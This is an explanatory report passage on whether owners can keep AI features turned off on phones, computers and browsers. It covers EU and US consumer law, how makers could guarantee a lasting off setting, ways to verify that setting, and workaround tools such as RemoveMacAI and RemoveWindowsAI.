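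The company may make such a change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. It must also tell the customer clearly and charge nothing extra, according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable notice. The customer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

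The right to leave early does not apply if the company lets customers keep the service without the change at no extra cost, as the fourth paragraph in Lexaris shows. This gives companies a reason to provide an off setting. If a mail provider adds AI summaries but lets subscribers keep the old inbox, they cannot leave early because of the summaries. But subscribers cannot demand the old inbox, because the company decides whether to offer it. To leave early, they would also have to show that the summaries had made the service worse, which is harder than showing that they never wanted them.

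Article 3(4) of the same directive excludes software and services that are built into or connected to goods and come with them under the sales contract. If it is unclear whether the contract includes the software, the law presumes that it does. A phone's operating system, a television's home screen and the assistant sold with a smart speaker therefore fall under the Sale of Goods Directive (2019/771), which has no equivalent of Article 19. This affects most of the owners in the earlier sections, since the software that changed was usually part of a device they had bought.

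The Sale of Goods Directive requires updates that keep goods in working order, including security updates. It places this duty on the seller, often a shop that cannot issue updates itself. If an update breaks a phone, the buyer can ask the shop for a remedy, but a working AI assistant is not a defect. Buyers may refuse updates, but once the seller has warned them of the consequences, they cannot claim for a defect that arises only because an update is missing.

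The gap does not cover an app that an owner downloads later under its own contract, or a subscription to Microsoft 365. An assistant that the maker adds three years after the sale is a harder case. The owner could argue that it did not come with the phone and therefore needs a separate contract, which would bring it under Article 19. No court appears to have decided this. Even if the owner won and ended that contract, the maker would not have to delete the assistant from the phone.

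### Uninstalling apps on designated systems

The Digital Markets Act applies to very large companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and only to the products named in each designation. These products include Windows, Android and the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, but not macOS or LG's television software. The Commission's first designations, in 2023, covered Amazon's marketplace and advertising business but not Alexa.

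Article 6(3) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to let users "easily un-install" any app on their operating systems. A gatekeeper can refuse only if the app is essential to the system or device and nobody else could technically offer it as a separate product. A chatbot meets neither condition, so Microsoft and Google would find it hard to defend a Copilot or Gemini app that European users could not remove.

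The article covers "software applications", but the company decides whether its AI features are separate apps. If it builds a writing tool into the keyboard or a summariser into the mail program, there may be no app to uninstall. Apple has integrated its AI features into version 27, so the rule covers less than it would if they were a separate app.

Article 6(3) also does not mention reinstallation. A separate ban on undermining the Act's obligations would probably apply to a gatekeeper whose updates kept restoring an app that users had removed, though the Commission does not appear to have brought such a case. Microsoft gave no reason for exempting European customers from its automatic Copilot installation, so the exemption is only weak evidence that this law changes what makers do.

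The article also lets users change defaults that steer them to a gatekeeper's own services, including a default assistant. This helps people who prefer another company's assistant, but not people who want no assistant at all.

### Consent to data processing and to storage

Cloud assistants handle personal data such as messages and voice recordings. If a company relies on consent to do this, the General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A company that obtained consent with one tap should not make people search through several settings pages to withdraw it.

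Withdrawing consent stops the processing that depended on it, but the company can leave the feature on the device. The company can also rely on a legal ground other than consent, such as performing a contract or pursuing its "legitimate interests", in which case there is no consent to withdraw. Users can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but the company may continue if it has compelling reasons. The regulation gives users the least help with an on-device model that sends nothing to its maker, because the maker may not be responsible for data it never receives.

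Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the source of cookie banners, requires consent before a company stores any information on a user's device, whether or not it is personal data. The exceptions are storage needed to transmit a communication and storage strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Hanff's complaint about Chrome's model file fits this text well, because the model is information, Google stores it on the user's computer, and a person who installed a browser did not explicitly request a language model.

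Google could argue that the model is part of the browser, which the user requested. Every software update stores information, and regulators have not generally demanded separate consent for each one. This argument is more convincing for scam detection, which can protect anyone who browses, than for a writing tool that the user has never opened. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the argument.

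In 2017 the European Parliament proposed that a new ePrivacy law should allow security updates without consent, provided they did not change the device's functions or the user's privacy settings. A security update that also added an AI assistant would not have qualified for this exemption. Users would have been able to postpone security updates or turn off automatic installation. The Parliament and the EU member states never agreed on the law, and the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

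### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts them safely. The button is for the people assigned to oversee the system, so a rejected job applicant cannot use it. A phone assistant that summarises messages is not high-risk, so Article 14 does not apply to it. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk systems.

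### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that includes an off switch for ordinary consumers. It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and replace 27 national versions of it with one directly applicable law. It would cover sales in shops as well as online, so *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) calls its title a misnomer. The Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) considers that a short time for so much redesign. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

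Article 17 would require services to let adults turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be foreseen to do so, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Digital Fairness Act*. Endless scrolling and autoplay are the main examples, but Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) notes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that Article 17 also covers certain AI interactions. It could apply to a companion chatbot that keeps people talking late into the night, but probably not to notification summaries or a writing assistant, because few people use those compulsively.

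Other parts of the proposal may matter more to device owners. Article 10 would ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, and an annex would ban ten specific practices. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, these include deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A laptop that asks after every update whether its owner wants to turn on the assistant could break the ban on repeated attempts. Apple's welcome screen of early 2025, which offered only "Continue", did not ask repeatedly, but it might count as manipulation under Article 10. The proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, which would help owners who saw that screen because pressing "Continue" involves no purchase.

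Sibony and colleagues also list Article 29 of the proposal, which would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. If an update turned a feature covered by Article 17 back on, the maker would probably violate Article 29 as well. Of the provisions considered here, Article 29 comes closest to ensuring that a feature stays off, but it would do so only for the narrow group of features that Article 17 covers.

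Article 26 covers AI agents that make purchases. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none, and could change that choice at any time. If someone pays the agent's provider to propose a purchase, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the setting. The rule would therefore let an owner stop a phone assistant from buying things without confirmation, but not remove the assistant.

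The main dispute is over the default. The Commission considered having addictive features off until users turn them on, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that many adults like these features, such as the daily streaks in exercise and language apps (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, wants them off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, fears that the switch will become another cookie banner.

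Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58 percent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because respondents chose to take part and the figure leaves out everyone who opposed EU action. Virkkunen's argument is also weak, because people who like streaks could turn them on. Their enjoyment is a reason to keep the feature available rather than to have it on by default.

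The 2005 directive remains in force until a final law applies. It covers practices before and after a sale, and a national regulator could use it against a setup screen that offers no way to refuse. Domínguez de Olazábal observes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design but has not stopped it from spreading, partly because regulators must prove unfairness case by case.

### The United States

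Fewer specific rules protect American owners. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, so it could bring a case against a maker that promises a feature will stay off after updates and then turns it back on. In February 2024, FTC staff warned companies that quietly rewriting their terms to use customers' data for AI could be unfair or deceptive. Owners cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, but many state consumer laws allow similar claims.

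The FTC would find it harder to act against a maker that never promised an off setting, because it would have to show that turning the feature on was unfair under the test it applied to Revolv. Losing 14 gigabytes of storage is a small injury to one person, but the FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial. Owners can reasonably avoid the harm if there is a working switch, but arguably not if there is no switch and the feature came with a security update. The maker would then argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, and it would have a strong defence if millions of people use the feature.

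No state or federal bill from 2025 or 2026 giving owners a right to disable AI on their devices appears to have become law. Two related measures cover disclosure and automated decisions, but neither would let owners remove an assistant from a phone. The Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require makers to disclose before a sale that a device contains a camera or microphone that buyers would not expect. California's new privacy rules let people opt out of automated systems that make significant decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan or a job.

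### The bundling argument

Several of these laws depend on whether an owner has freely accepted a feature, and many owners arguably have not. A device without security updates becomes more dangerous to use every month, as attackers learn about flaws that the maker has already repaired elsewhere. If the maker supplies the repairs only together with new features, an owner has to take both or neither. Accepting such an update is therefore not evidence that the owner wanted an AI assistant included in it, because they may have wanted only the repairs.

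Under a similar principle in European data protection law, consent may not be freely given if a company makes a service conditional on agreeing to data processing that the service does not need. The American judges who revived the PlayStation 3 case also treated the penalty for refusing an update as a possible sign of unfairness. Losing security updates is a heavier penalty than losing online games, and it affects other people too, because criminals can use an unprotected device to attack someone else's. Some Windows users avoided updates after one bad experience, which suggests that some owners will go without both the AI features and the security updates.

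The strength of the argument depends on what happens after installation. If the owner can turn the assistant off in ten seconds and it stays off, the bundle is a minor inconvenience. If each monthly update turns it back on, the owner has to notice and turn it off again every time. If there is no switch, as with much of Apple's version 27, owners can avoid the features only by giving up the updates.

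Makers reply that separate updates are expensive and can make devices less safe. If owners can separately refuse the code for each of ten new features, the maker has up to 1,024 versions of the system to repair and test. A fix written for one version may fail on another, and rarely used versions get the least testing. Microsoft made this case in 2016, when it stopped offering individual patches for Windows 7 and 8.1 and said that computers with different sets of patches had caused errors and made updates less reliable. Some repairs also replace an old component with a new one, so no separate fix exists.

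If a maker adds ten features in a fixed order and owners can only choose where to stop, it has to support eleven versions, compared with 1,024 if owners could refuse each feature separately. It can reduce that further by supporting only one old version for a limited time. Microsoft continued to offer organisations a security-only update for Windows 7 after 2016. Supporting old versions costs money, which would be a greater burden for a small television maker than for Apple or Microsoft.

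The makers' reply is also about code, but many owners object only to the feature running. A maker can send everyone the same update, including the assistant's code, and leave the assistant off for owners who refused it. The maker then has only one version to repair. It still has to test that version with the assistant off, but it has to do that anyway if it sells devices or serves countries where the assistant is unavailable. This would not satisfy an owner who wants the model files gone, but the maker could leave those out too, since Chrome already works without its model.

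From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to separate security updates from feature updates where they can. It does not require them to keep a feature off after its owner has refused it, although that would be cheaper.

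## What a guaranteed off state would require of the maker

No law yet obliges makers to keep a refused feature off, so for now a guarantee would have to come from the way they build their software. An exact version fits in one sentence:

> If a feature is off and the owner has not authorised a change, the feature is off after every later event.

A guaranteed off state means that once the owner switches a feature off, it stays off through any number of updates, restarts, remote configuration changes, account syncs and similar events, unless the owner authorises a change. Computer scientists call a property like this an invariant. To establish it, the maker has to show that each kind of event leaves the feature off if it was off before, because a single kind that doesn't would break the guarantee. The maker doesn't have to check every possible sequence of events.

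The maker has to keep the feature off on its servers as well as on the device. "Authorise" has to mean an act that names the feature and that the owner could have declined. Pressing "Continue" on Apple's welcome screen or leaving automatic updates on would not count.

A factory reset can reasonably end the guarantee, since the owner starts it and may be about to sell the device. The setup screens would then have to let the next owner refuse the AI features.

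### An inventory of what the switch covers

The maker first has to list the components the guarantee covers. Each entry should name the feature, the model it uses, where that model runs, and what stops working without it.

Parts of such a list exist. Microsoft points developers to a Windows settings page called AI Components, which shows the models on the computer, but an owner also needs to know which features use them. Mozilla's *AIControls*, a manual for administrators, lists eight Firefox features, up from five in February 2026 with the addition of Smart Window, speech recognition and custom widgets.

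An inventory also has to describe its entries correctly. The manual says that Smart Window covers "AI-powered window arrangement features". Few readers would guess from this that, in Mozilla's source code, Smart Window lets the user choose a language model and can build up memories from conversations and browsing history.

Apple owners have less information. After installing iOS 27, Dormann (2026) could not tell whether AI settings existed outside the Screen Time restrictions for Siri. Dormann also could not tell whether the new Siri with every restriction applied involved less AI than Siri Classic with everything allowed.

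Outsiders can reconstruct part of an inventory, but it takes a lot of work. For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's compiled programs and tested its AI features one by one on macOS 15.4. Proofreading and rewriting ran on the Mac, but summarising the same text or turning it into a table sent it to Apple's servers. The system chose where to process the text without notifying the user.

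### A setting with three values

The maker then has to store each choice so that a refusal looks different from no choice at all. Suppose a feature is off by default in one version, and the next update changes the default to on:

| | Owner who refused | Owner who never chose |
|---|---|---|
| Two values, before the update | Off | Off |
| Two values, after the update | **On** | On |
| Three values, before the update | Off | Never chosen |
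| Three values, after the update | Off | Never chosen, so the feature runs |

Firefox's settings store can lose a refusal in the same way as the two-valued setting in the table. According to Mozilla's *libpref*, if a user sets a preference to its default value, Firefox deletes the user's value unless developers have marked the setting as "sticky". Without that mark, Firefox keeps no record that someone refused a feature that was already off, and the feature would turn on for them if the default later changed to on.

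An old Mozilla bug report describes a more complicated case. An extension changes a setting from 1 to 2, and the user changes it back to 1. A browser upgrade then disables the extension because it is incompatible, so the default returns to 1. The user's choice now matches the default, so Firefox drops it when the user quits. If the user later installs a newer version of the extension, nothing stops it from applying its own value.

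Firefox's AI controls avoid confusing a refusal with the default setting by storing one of four values for each feature: "default", "available", "enabled" or "blocked". A refusal is stored as "blocked".

Windows also keeps a record of some refusals. Mercer (2017) told administrators in *Retaining Removed Pre-Provisioned AppX Packages Across Feature Updates* that, starting with Windows 10 version 1703, feature updates would no longer reinstall built-in apps that a user had uninstalled. Apps that administrators had removed for everyone still came back, and Mercer expected the next feature update to fix this. The Windows Club's *Stop Windows 10 from reinstalling Apps after a Feature Update* explains that removing such an app's package creates a registry entry. The entry can stop only installers that check it, and the Office and Edge updaters, which have installed versions of Copilot, might not.

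Three values do not help if an update removes the setting itself, as the update to Apple's version 27 did.

The maker therefore needs rules for carrying refusals forward:

- If it splits a feature in two, both parts inherit "off".
- If it merges a refused feature with one the owner uses, the refused functions stay off until the owner turns them on.
- It deletes a refusal only when it deletes the feature.

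These rules conflict with the good practice of removing old settings. Mozilla advises its developers to consider removing a setting once the feature it controls is mature, and mentions one that nobody had used for 17 years. That advice is sensible for most settings, but a maker offering this guarantee would have to keep the ones owners have used to turn AI features off.

### Features that arrive later

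A feature added after the owner made their choice has no stored value, so it must inherit one. In Firefox's code that value is "default", which makes the feature follow the master switch until the owner chooses a different setting for it.

The maker has to connect some features to the off switch separately. In Firefox, AI for browser extensions has no menu of its own because it is a trial, so a separate line of code turns it off along with the rest.

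The maker also decides what counts as an AI feature. It could call a new summary tool "search" and exclude it from the off switch. To prevent this, the guarantee should depend on what a feature does, such as loading a generative model, not on its name.

### One enforcement point

Having each feature check the setting for itself is risky. According to Mozilla's manual, the administrators' policy for eight Firefox features affects 14 internal settings, three of them for the chatbot. Enforcing the setting in one place is safer, and the natural place is the service that loads models, because every feature, including the maker's own, has to request models from it.

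Windows and Apple's systems already offer outside apps a similar check. On Windows, an app can check whether a model is ready, and Microsoft's *AIFeatureReadyState Enum* lists seven possible results. One, "DisabledByUser", means the model "has been removed or disabled". Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* likewise tells developers to verify that the on-device model is available before using it.

Apple's checks also show how an enforcement point can fail. Apps use one of them to find out whether Writing Tools are available. In *UIWritingToolsCoordinator isWritingToolsAvailable Functionality on iOS 27*, an Apple engineer confirmed that it reports them as available even if the user has not enabled the AI features. An app that follows Apple's advice will therefore show the Writing Tools button to someone who refused those features, and pressing it opens Settings.

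The check for whether the language model is available may have changed its meaning with an update. In *Why is SystemLanguageModel.default.availability tied to user enabling talk / press side button*, a developer testing the first beta of iOS 27 found the model unavailable unless the owner had turned on a spoken command or the side button for Siri. Owners who did not want to talk to Siri would also have lost AI functions in other apps. The finished version may behave differently, but a maker cannot base a guarantee on a check whose meaning changes between versions.

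Apple could probably enforce an off setting without redesigning its system. Dittmar and colleagues found that AI requests from all apps go first to the same background program. A second program then decides whether the device or Apple's servers will handle each request. A check in the first program could stop all requests, and a check in the second could keep them on the device, an option Apple does not offer. The researchers examined iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5, so version 27 may work differently.

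A control in the operating system cannot stop an app from running a model it includes or sending text to its company's servers. The owner has to turn off those features in the app's settings or delete the app.

### Deleting the weights and refusing new ones

The maker has to block downloads before it deletes the model weights, or the system may fetch them again, as Chrome did. Microsoft tells developers whose model is missing to check for updates, which is the right advice if there is a fault but not if the owner has refused the model. Windows can also make a model unavailable when it cleans the disk, so a missing file does not show what the owner wants. The maker therefore has to record the owner's refusal separately.

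Several features can share one model. The maker should keep the weights as long as the owner allows any feature that needs them, and delete them when the owner turns off the last one. After that, the download service has to check the record of the owner's choice before every download, because makers replace models often. Apple lists three versions of its on-device model since version 26 of its operating systems, the latest released with version 27.0.

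The free tool RemoveMacAI shows that a Mac already has the parts needed for a guaranteed off state. According to the description Tsai quotes, it applies Apple's own restrictions for managed devices and deletes the models through Apple's service for managing them. It then redirects each download to a port on the Mac that accepts no connections. The owner can reverse these changes, and the tool leaves macOS's built-in system protection on. Apple could do the same more simply by having its download service check for the owner's refusal before downloading a model.

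### The same refusal on the maker's servers

The device should always accept a remote instruction to turn a feature off, so that the maker can shut down a feature under attack. It should accept an instruction to turn one on only if the owner has not refused that feature. If the device enforces this rule itself, the maker's servers do not need a record of who refused.

Account sync needs a similar rule, so that enabling a feature on one device never overrides a refusal on another. Firefox already accepts a synced setting only if the computer has a local marker allowing that setting to sync, and only about 70 settings have one by default. It previously let other devices push settings without the marker, which Mozilla's manual describes as insecure.

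Some cloud features do not need the device. A mail provider can summarise messages on its servers before the phone fetches them, and only a refusal stored with the account can stop that. The disadvantage is that the provider then knows which customers refuse AI.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests, so that nobody could single out one person's requests. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device leaves information that identifies the owner out of the request's routing data, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. The servers therefore cannot check whether the sender has turned off AI features, so the device has to block the request itself.

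### Testing every update

Before each release, the maker should install the previous version on test devices, turn the features off, apply the update, restart, and load the newest remote configuration. If any feature is back on or any model has returned, the maker should not release the update. Firefox already has automated tests of this kind for individual settings. Debian's copy of one test file, *testPrefStickyUser.js*, contains a choice that Firefox has to keep even though it matches the default.

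Mozilla admits that most combinations of Firefox's settings are untested. Eight features with three values each have 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. To guarantee the off state, the maker needs only nine tests, one for each feature turned off alone and one for all eight turned off together. If people may be updating from any of 12 older versions, the maker needs 108 test runs.

Assume again that each update preserves an off setting with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The setting survives two years of monthly updates with probability 0.98²⁴, or about 0.62, so more than a third of owners would see the feature come back at least once. If an owner needed five separate settings with the same failure rate, all five would survive with probability 0.98¹²⁰, or about 0.09, which is an argument for a master switch.

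For 99 percent of owners to keep a single setting for two years, each update could fail on no more than about 1 device in 2,400. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the maker would need about 7,150 tests without a failure. A maker could do this with automated tests on simulated devices, but most outside researchers could not.

The 62 percent figure depends on the strong assumption that failures at different updates are independent. Suppose instead that the same 2 percent of devices lose the setting at every update because of something unusual about them, and the rest never do. The average failure rate per update is the same, but 98 percent of owners keep their setting for two years. Real failures probably fall somewhere in between.

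### Why the guarantee still rests on trust

The maker signs all of the software in this design, so its next update can change any part of it. The update can rewrite the stored refusal, make the enforcement point ignore it, or move the assistant into a program that does not check for it. The tests do not help if the maker changes the expected result.

Encryption solves a similar problem for stored data. Apple says its file encryption prevents even Apple from guessing an owner's passcode. This works because the files can't be read without a secret that the owner holds. An assistant can start without any such secret. The device could require the passcode before turning a feature on, but the maker's software would enforce that requirement, and an update could remove it.

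A maker might also act under pressure. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek, a member of the Google team that publishes Android's software records, warns that a secret court order or a dishonest employee could put altered software on somebody's phone. A bug or a business decision is more likely to turn an AI feature back on. A physical switch that cuts power to a microphone does not depend on signed software, but it cannot turn off a writing assistant.

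### What outsiders could check

Outsiders cannot stop a maker from breaking the guarantee, but they could make a breach easier to detect.

**Reproducible builds** let anyone compile a program's published source code and get exactly the same file the maker distributes. If the files match, the maker has not added anything that is missing from the source. According to davek, the messaging app Signal offers reproducible builds on Android but cannot on iPhones, because Apple makes them impossible for apps. Someone still has to read the source code to check that it respects an off setting. The maker also has to publish that code, which Apple and Microsoft do not do for their complete operating systems.

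Source code can also give a false picture of what a server does. Apple publishes part of the code for Private Cloud Compute, including a check of the signature on a digital token that shows a device may use the service. Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the signature with zeros and the server still answered, so the check was apparently not active. Attackers could not get in this way, because they still needed a second valid token. A check for an owner's refusal could be inactive too, and reading the source code would not reveal it.

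**Public logs** record every official release in a list that the maker can add to but not edit. Each entry feeds into the calculation of a single number, so altering an old entry would change that number and reveal the alteration. Google, for example, cannot delete a test entry that it added to one of its logs by mistake.

In May 2026 Google extended its logs, which had covered the system software of its Pixel phones, to its own Android apps and some system modules. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* explains that a signature shows where software came from, while a log entry shows that Google intended to release it. A special version sent to one person would be missing from the log, but an update that turned an assistant back on for everyone would be logged like any other release. Google's description does not cover the configuration files it uses to switch features remotely.

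Few owners will check a log themselves. The check described in Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* requires a computer, a tool for connecting to the phone, and a verification program that the owner has to build. Researchers can check the log for them, and a log can also expose a maker's mistakes. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, a 2017 paper, tested a log for a Linux software installer on two years of real updates and found programs whose source code was missing.

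**Attestation** is signed evidence from a device's hardware about which software it is running. Apple's phones use it to check Apple's servers. Each server's hardware signs a measurement of its software, and the phone compares this with a public log and encrypts its request so that only servers that pass can read it. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to servers in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the evidence for the most sensitive components there comes from at least two independent hardware vendors.

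Apple's devices check what software its servers are running. To confirm an off state, the owner would need the reverse, with the phone sending someone else proof of what it is running. Even then, this proof, called attestation, identifies the software without showing what it does, and Apple still decides which server software its devices trust.

**Independent testing** is the only one of these methods that observes whether a feature stays off. A laboratory can run the year-long experiment on many devices, but its results cover only the versions and devices it tested. An audit may cover something else. Apple (2026) published a report, bearing the name of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, on the controls over its system for provisioning Private Cloud Compute in the year to April 2026. The report's criteria are security, processing integrity and confidentiality, so it doesn't show whether a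 phone keeps an AI feature off.

The methods catch different failures:

| Method | Altered version for one owner | Update that turns a feature on for everyone | Feature turned on from the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | Yes, if the owner compares the installed file | Yes, if someone reads the source code | No |
| Public log | Yes, if someone checks the device against it | No | No |
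| Attestation | Yes, together with a log | No | No |
| Independent testing | No | Yes, on the devices tested | Only if the test devices receive the change |

These methods work better together. If a laboratory finds that a version respects the off setting, a log can show that the maker released that same version to everyone, and attestation can show that a particular phone is running it. Remote configuration remains the largest gap, though the maker could close much of it by publishing its configuration files in the log too. None of these methods can show whether a future version will respect the off setting.

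### Accessibility, security and lock-out

A master switch could accidentally turn off AI features that help people with disabilities. Speech recognition is on Mozilla's list, and someone who cannot type may depend on it. Blocking a feature may also affect people other than the user. When a Firefox user adds an image to a PDF, the browser can suggest a description for readers who cannot see it. If the user blocks this feature and writes no description, the image will have no description for those readers.

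This is a reason to allow exceptions, as Firefox does, and to tell owners what they will lose. Firefox lists the main affected features before the user confirms the block. The switch should not affect accessibility functions that don't use a generative model, such as ordinary screen readers.

Security software is harder to separate from AI features because it can use the same components. TweakTown's *Get ready for more AI in Windows 11 apps* reports that the antivirus company McAfee uses Windows ML, a shared Windows service for running models, to detect scams and faked videos. If Microsoft put the enforcement point in Windows ML and refused every request, it would also turn off this protection. The enforcement point therefore has to distinguish requests by purpose.

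Exempting security functions from the off switch creates a loophole, because a maker could label an assistant as a security feature. A separate setting for security functions would limit this abuse by letting the owner see which functions are exempt and, after a warning, turn them off too. An owner who keeps scam detection may have to keep the model weights, but the maker could still prevent the writing assistant from using them.

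Finally, owners might lock themselves out. Someone who turned off voice control and later lost their sight could struggle to find the setting that turns it on again. A person might also forget the choice and think the device is broken. The owner can authorise a change at any time under the guarantee, so the lock need not be permanent. The maker should make the setting easy to find with a screen reader, and an app that needs a disabled model should be able to explain why it doesn't work. Microsoft's "DisabledByUser" answer gives Windows apps the information to do this.

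An organisation can lock Firefox's AI controls so that employees cannot change them. A private owner has little reason to lock them on a personal laptop, though a parent might want to on a child's. On a shared computer, the setting should apply to each user separately, so that one person can turn off AI features without disabling another person's translations.

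## What owners can enforce without the maker

If a device's maker offers no lasting off setting, the owner can still use controls meant for administrators, refuse updates, block the device's connections, replace its operating system, or buy hardware with physical switches.

### RemoveMacAI, step by step

Three weeks after Apple released macOS 27 without a master switch, the developer Om Lahore was offering RemoveMacAI, a free tool that does roughly what the old switch did, but only on Macs with Apple's own processors. *RemoveMacAI turns off Apple Intelligence on macOS 27 and deletes its models* (Zorz, 2026) describes most of this.

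The owner runs the tool by pasting one line into Terminal, the Mac's command window. The tool then lists which AI features are on and asks for confirmation. A trial mode shows the changes without making them, and the owner can choose to keep any feature.

Next, the tool opens System Settings and presents a configuration profile, a file of settings like those organisations use to manage their Macs. macOS requires a person to approve it. The profile applies Apple's own restrictions to the AI features and, where Apple provides none, forces the ordinary setting to "off". It also replaces the download address of each removed model with a port on the Mac where no program is listening, so attempts by macOS to download the model fail.

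The tool removes the models through Apple's asset service, the part of macOS that manages such downloads. It does not edit system files directly, so System Integrity Protection, which guards those files, stays on. According to Zorz, this frees about 12 gigabytes.

While it works, the tool disables the features, removes the models and blocks their return. Besides the assistant, the owner loses Visual Intelligence and natural-language editing in Calendar, and other companies' apps can no longer use Apple's on-device model. Dictation still works because it has its own models. A process named Siri also keeps running because the Spotlight window uses that name in macOS 27. This may explain some of the processes that alarmed David Bushell.

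Antipov (2026) points out in *Apple забрала у macOS кнопку «выключить ИИ»* that the owner also has to trust a stranger's software. The code is public, but few owners will read it before running it, and a configuration profile can change much more than AI settings. An app version with buttons and menus, reported in AppleInsider's *You can turn off & delete Apple Intelligence with an app now* (2026), takes less skill to use, but the owner still has to trust it.

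### Why an update could undo it

TechSpot's *This script removes Apple Intelligence from macOS 27* calls the tool a "permanent solution" that stops future updates from bringing the models back. Nobody could have tested that, since macOS 27 was three weeks old. The design suggests at least three ways for an update to get past it:

- Apple releases a model under a new name. The profile redirects only the models it lists, so macOS would download the new one normally.
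- Apple adds a feature that no existing restriction covers.
- Apple changes how the asset service finds its downloads, and macOS ignores the redirected address.

None of these requires Apple to oppose the tool, but ソフトアンテナ's *Apple Intelligence削除ツール「RemoveMacAI」登場、便利だけどリスクあり*, a Japanese review, adds that Apple could also tighten macOS to block it. According to Antipov, Lahore had tested the project on macOS 27.0, but owners who have installed the first small update, 27.0.1, need version 0.2.3 of the tool or later. The AI features therefore stay off only as long as Lahore or somebody else keeps the tool compatible with new versions of macOS.

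In a 2025 forum thread about earlier versions of macOS, a user called Altis complained that Apple Intelligence took up 9.27 gigabytes even when disabled, and that its files began downloading again within minutes of being deleted. Another participant suggested locking the two folders that held the models so that macOS could not write to them. But the person who had first identified those folders, in January, found them gone under macOS 15.4, while the Mac still reported 10.55 gigabytes of Apple Intelligence data. Locking the folders would therefore not have kept the data off the Mac.

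### A Windows script and a Windows policy

The nearest Windows equivalent is RemoveWindowsAI, a script by the developer zoicware. Pureinfotech's *How to completely remove all AI features on Windows 11* reports that the script can disable the AI features, remove their components, block reinstallation and undo its own changes.

RemoveWindowsAI goes deeper into the system than RemoveMacAI. A copy of its description on ecosyste.ms lists registry changes, the forced removal of AI app packages, and the deletion of hidden Copilot installers, Recall's stored data and machine-learning libraries. Forced removal is sometimes the only way to get rid of a package. In the thread where Houlton could not remove Copilot with the usual commands, an automated reply suggested that Windows may mark the package as non-removable.

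Forcibly removing AI components is also riskier. A library that runs models may serve other programs, such as antivirus software that uses Windows ML to look for scams. A later Windows update may restore the missing parts or fail because it expects to find them. The script's maintainers add coverage of a new AI feature only after Microsoft has shipped it in the stable version of Windows, so owners have to run the script again to cover new features.

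An AppLocker rule blocks Copilot without deleting anything. Windows enforces the rule, so Copilot stays blocked even if an update reinstalls the same package. But a rule that identifies the program by name stops working if Microsoft renames the program, as happened when Microsoft merged the two Copilot apps.

Switching off a browser's AI settings may not stop it from downloading the AI model. In *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (2025), vvanglro hulk reported that the model kept downloading after the Gemini Nano options were switched off in Chrome's experimental flags. Thomas Steiner of Google replied that scam detection now used the model too. A flag controls only one use of the model, while the administrators' policy for Chrome and Edge stops the download, so the policy is the better tool even for a private owner.

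### Refusing updates

Owners can avoid the new features in system updates by not installing the updates, although app updates and remote configuration can still add some. Skipping updates leaves the device less secure, because makers bundle security fixes with features, and attackers can compare the old program with the repaired one to find the flaw.

Staying on an older major version is safer while the maker still fixes it. A Mac on macOS 26 has the master switch for Apple Intelligence and still receives security fixes. Apple has usually patched the two versions before the current one, so macOS 26 would get fixes until about autumn 2028, but Apple does not promise this and does not bring every fix to older systems. Some participants in Altis's thread recommended going back further, to macOS 15.1, which is a poor choice because it lacks every fix since late 2024.

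New software also eventually stops supporting old systems. In the comments on Tsai's post about mandatory Apple Intelligence, one reader planned to stay on macOS 15, and a developer asked how that could work for people who make apps. In June 2026, the last version of Apple's programming software, Xcode, to run on macOS 15 was already two releases behind.

iPhone owners have less room. Apple's servers approve each installation of iOS, and Apple stops approving an old version soon after its successor arrives. Someone who has moved to iOS 27 therefore cannot return to the switch in iOS 26.

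BetaNews' *Strip the AI from Windows 11 with this handy script* mentions staying on Windows 10. Microsoft ended free support for that system in October 2025, then offered private owners one more year of fixes. Staying on Windows 10 does not avoid AI features entirely, because updates in late 2024 installed the Copilot app there too.

### Blocking the network

Before a device contacts a server, it usually asks a name server for that server's numerical address. A blocker such as Pi-hole, a free program that runs on a small computer at home, answers these requests for the whole household. It returns a useless address for any name on its blocklist, so the device never reaches the server. A router's firewall can also block the server by dropping the connection.

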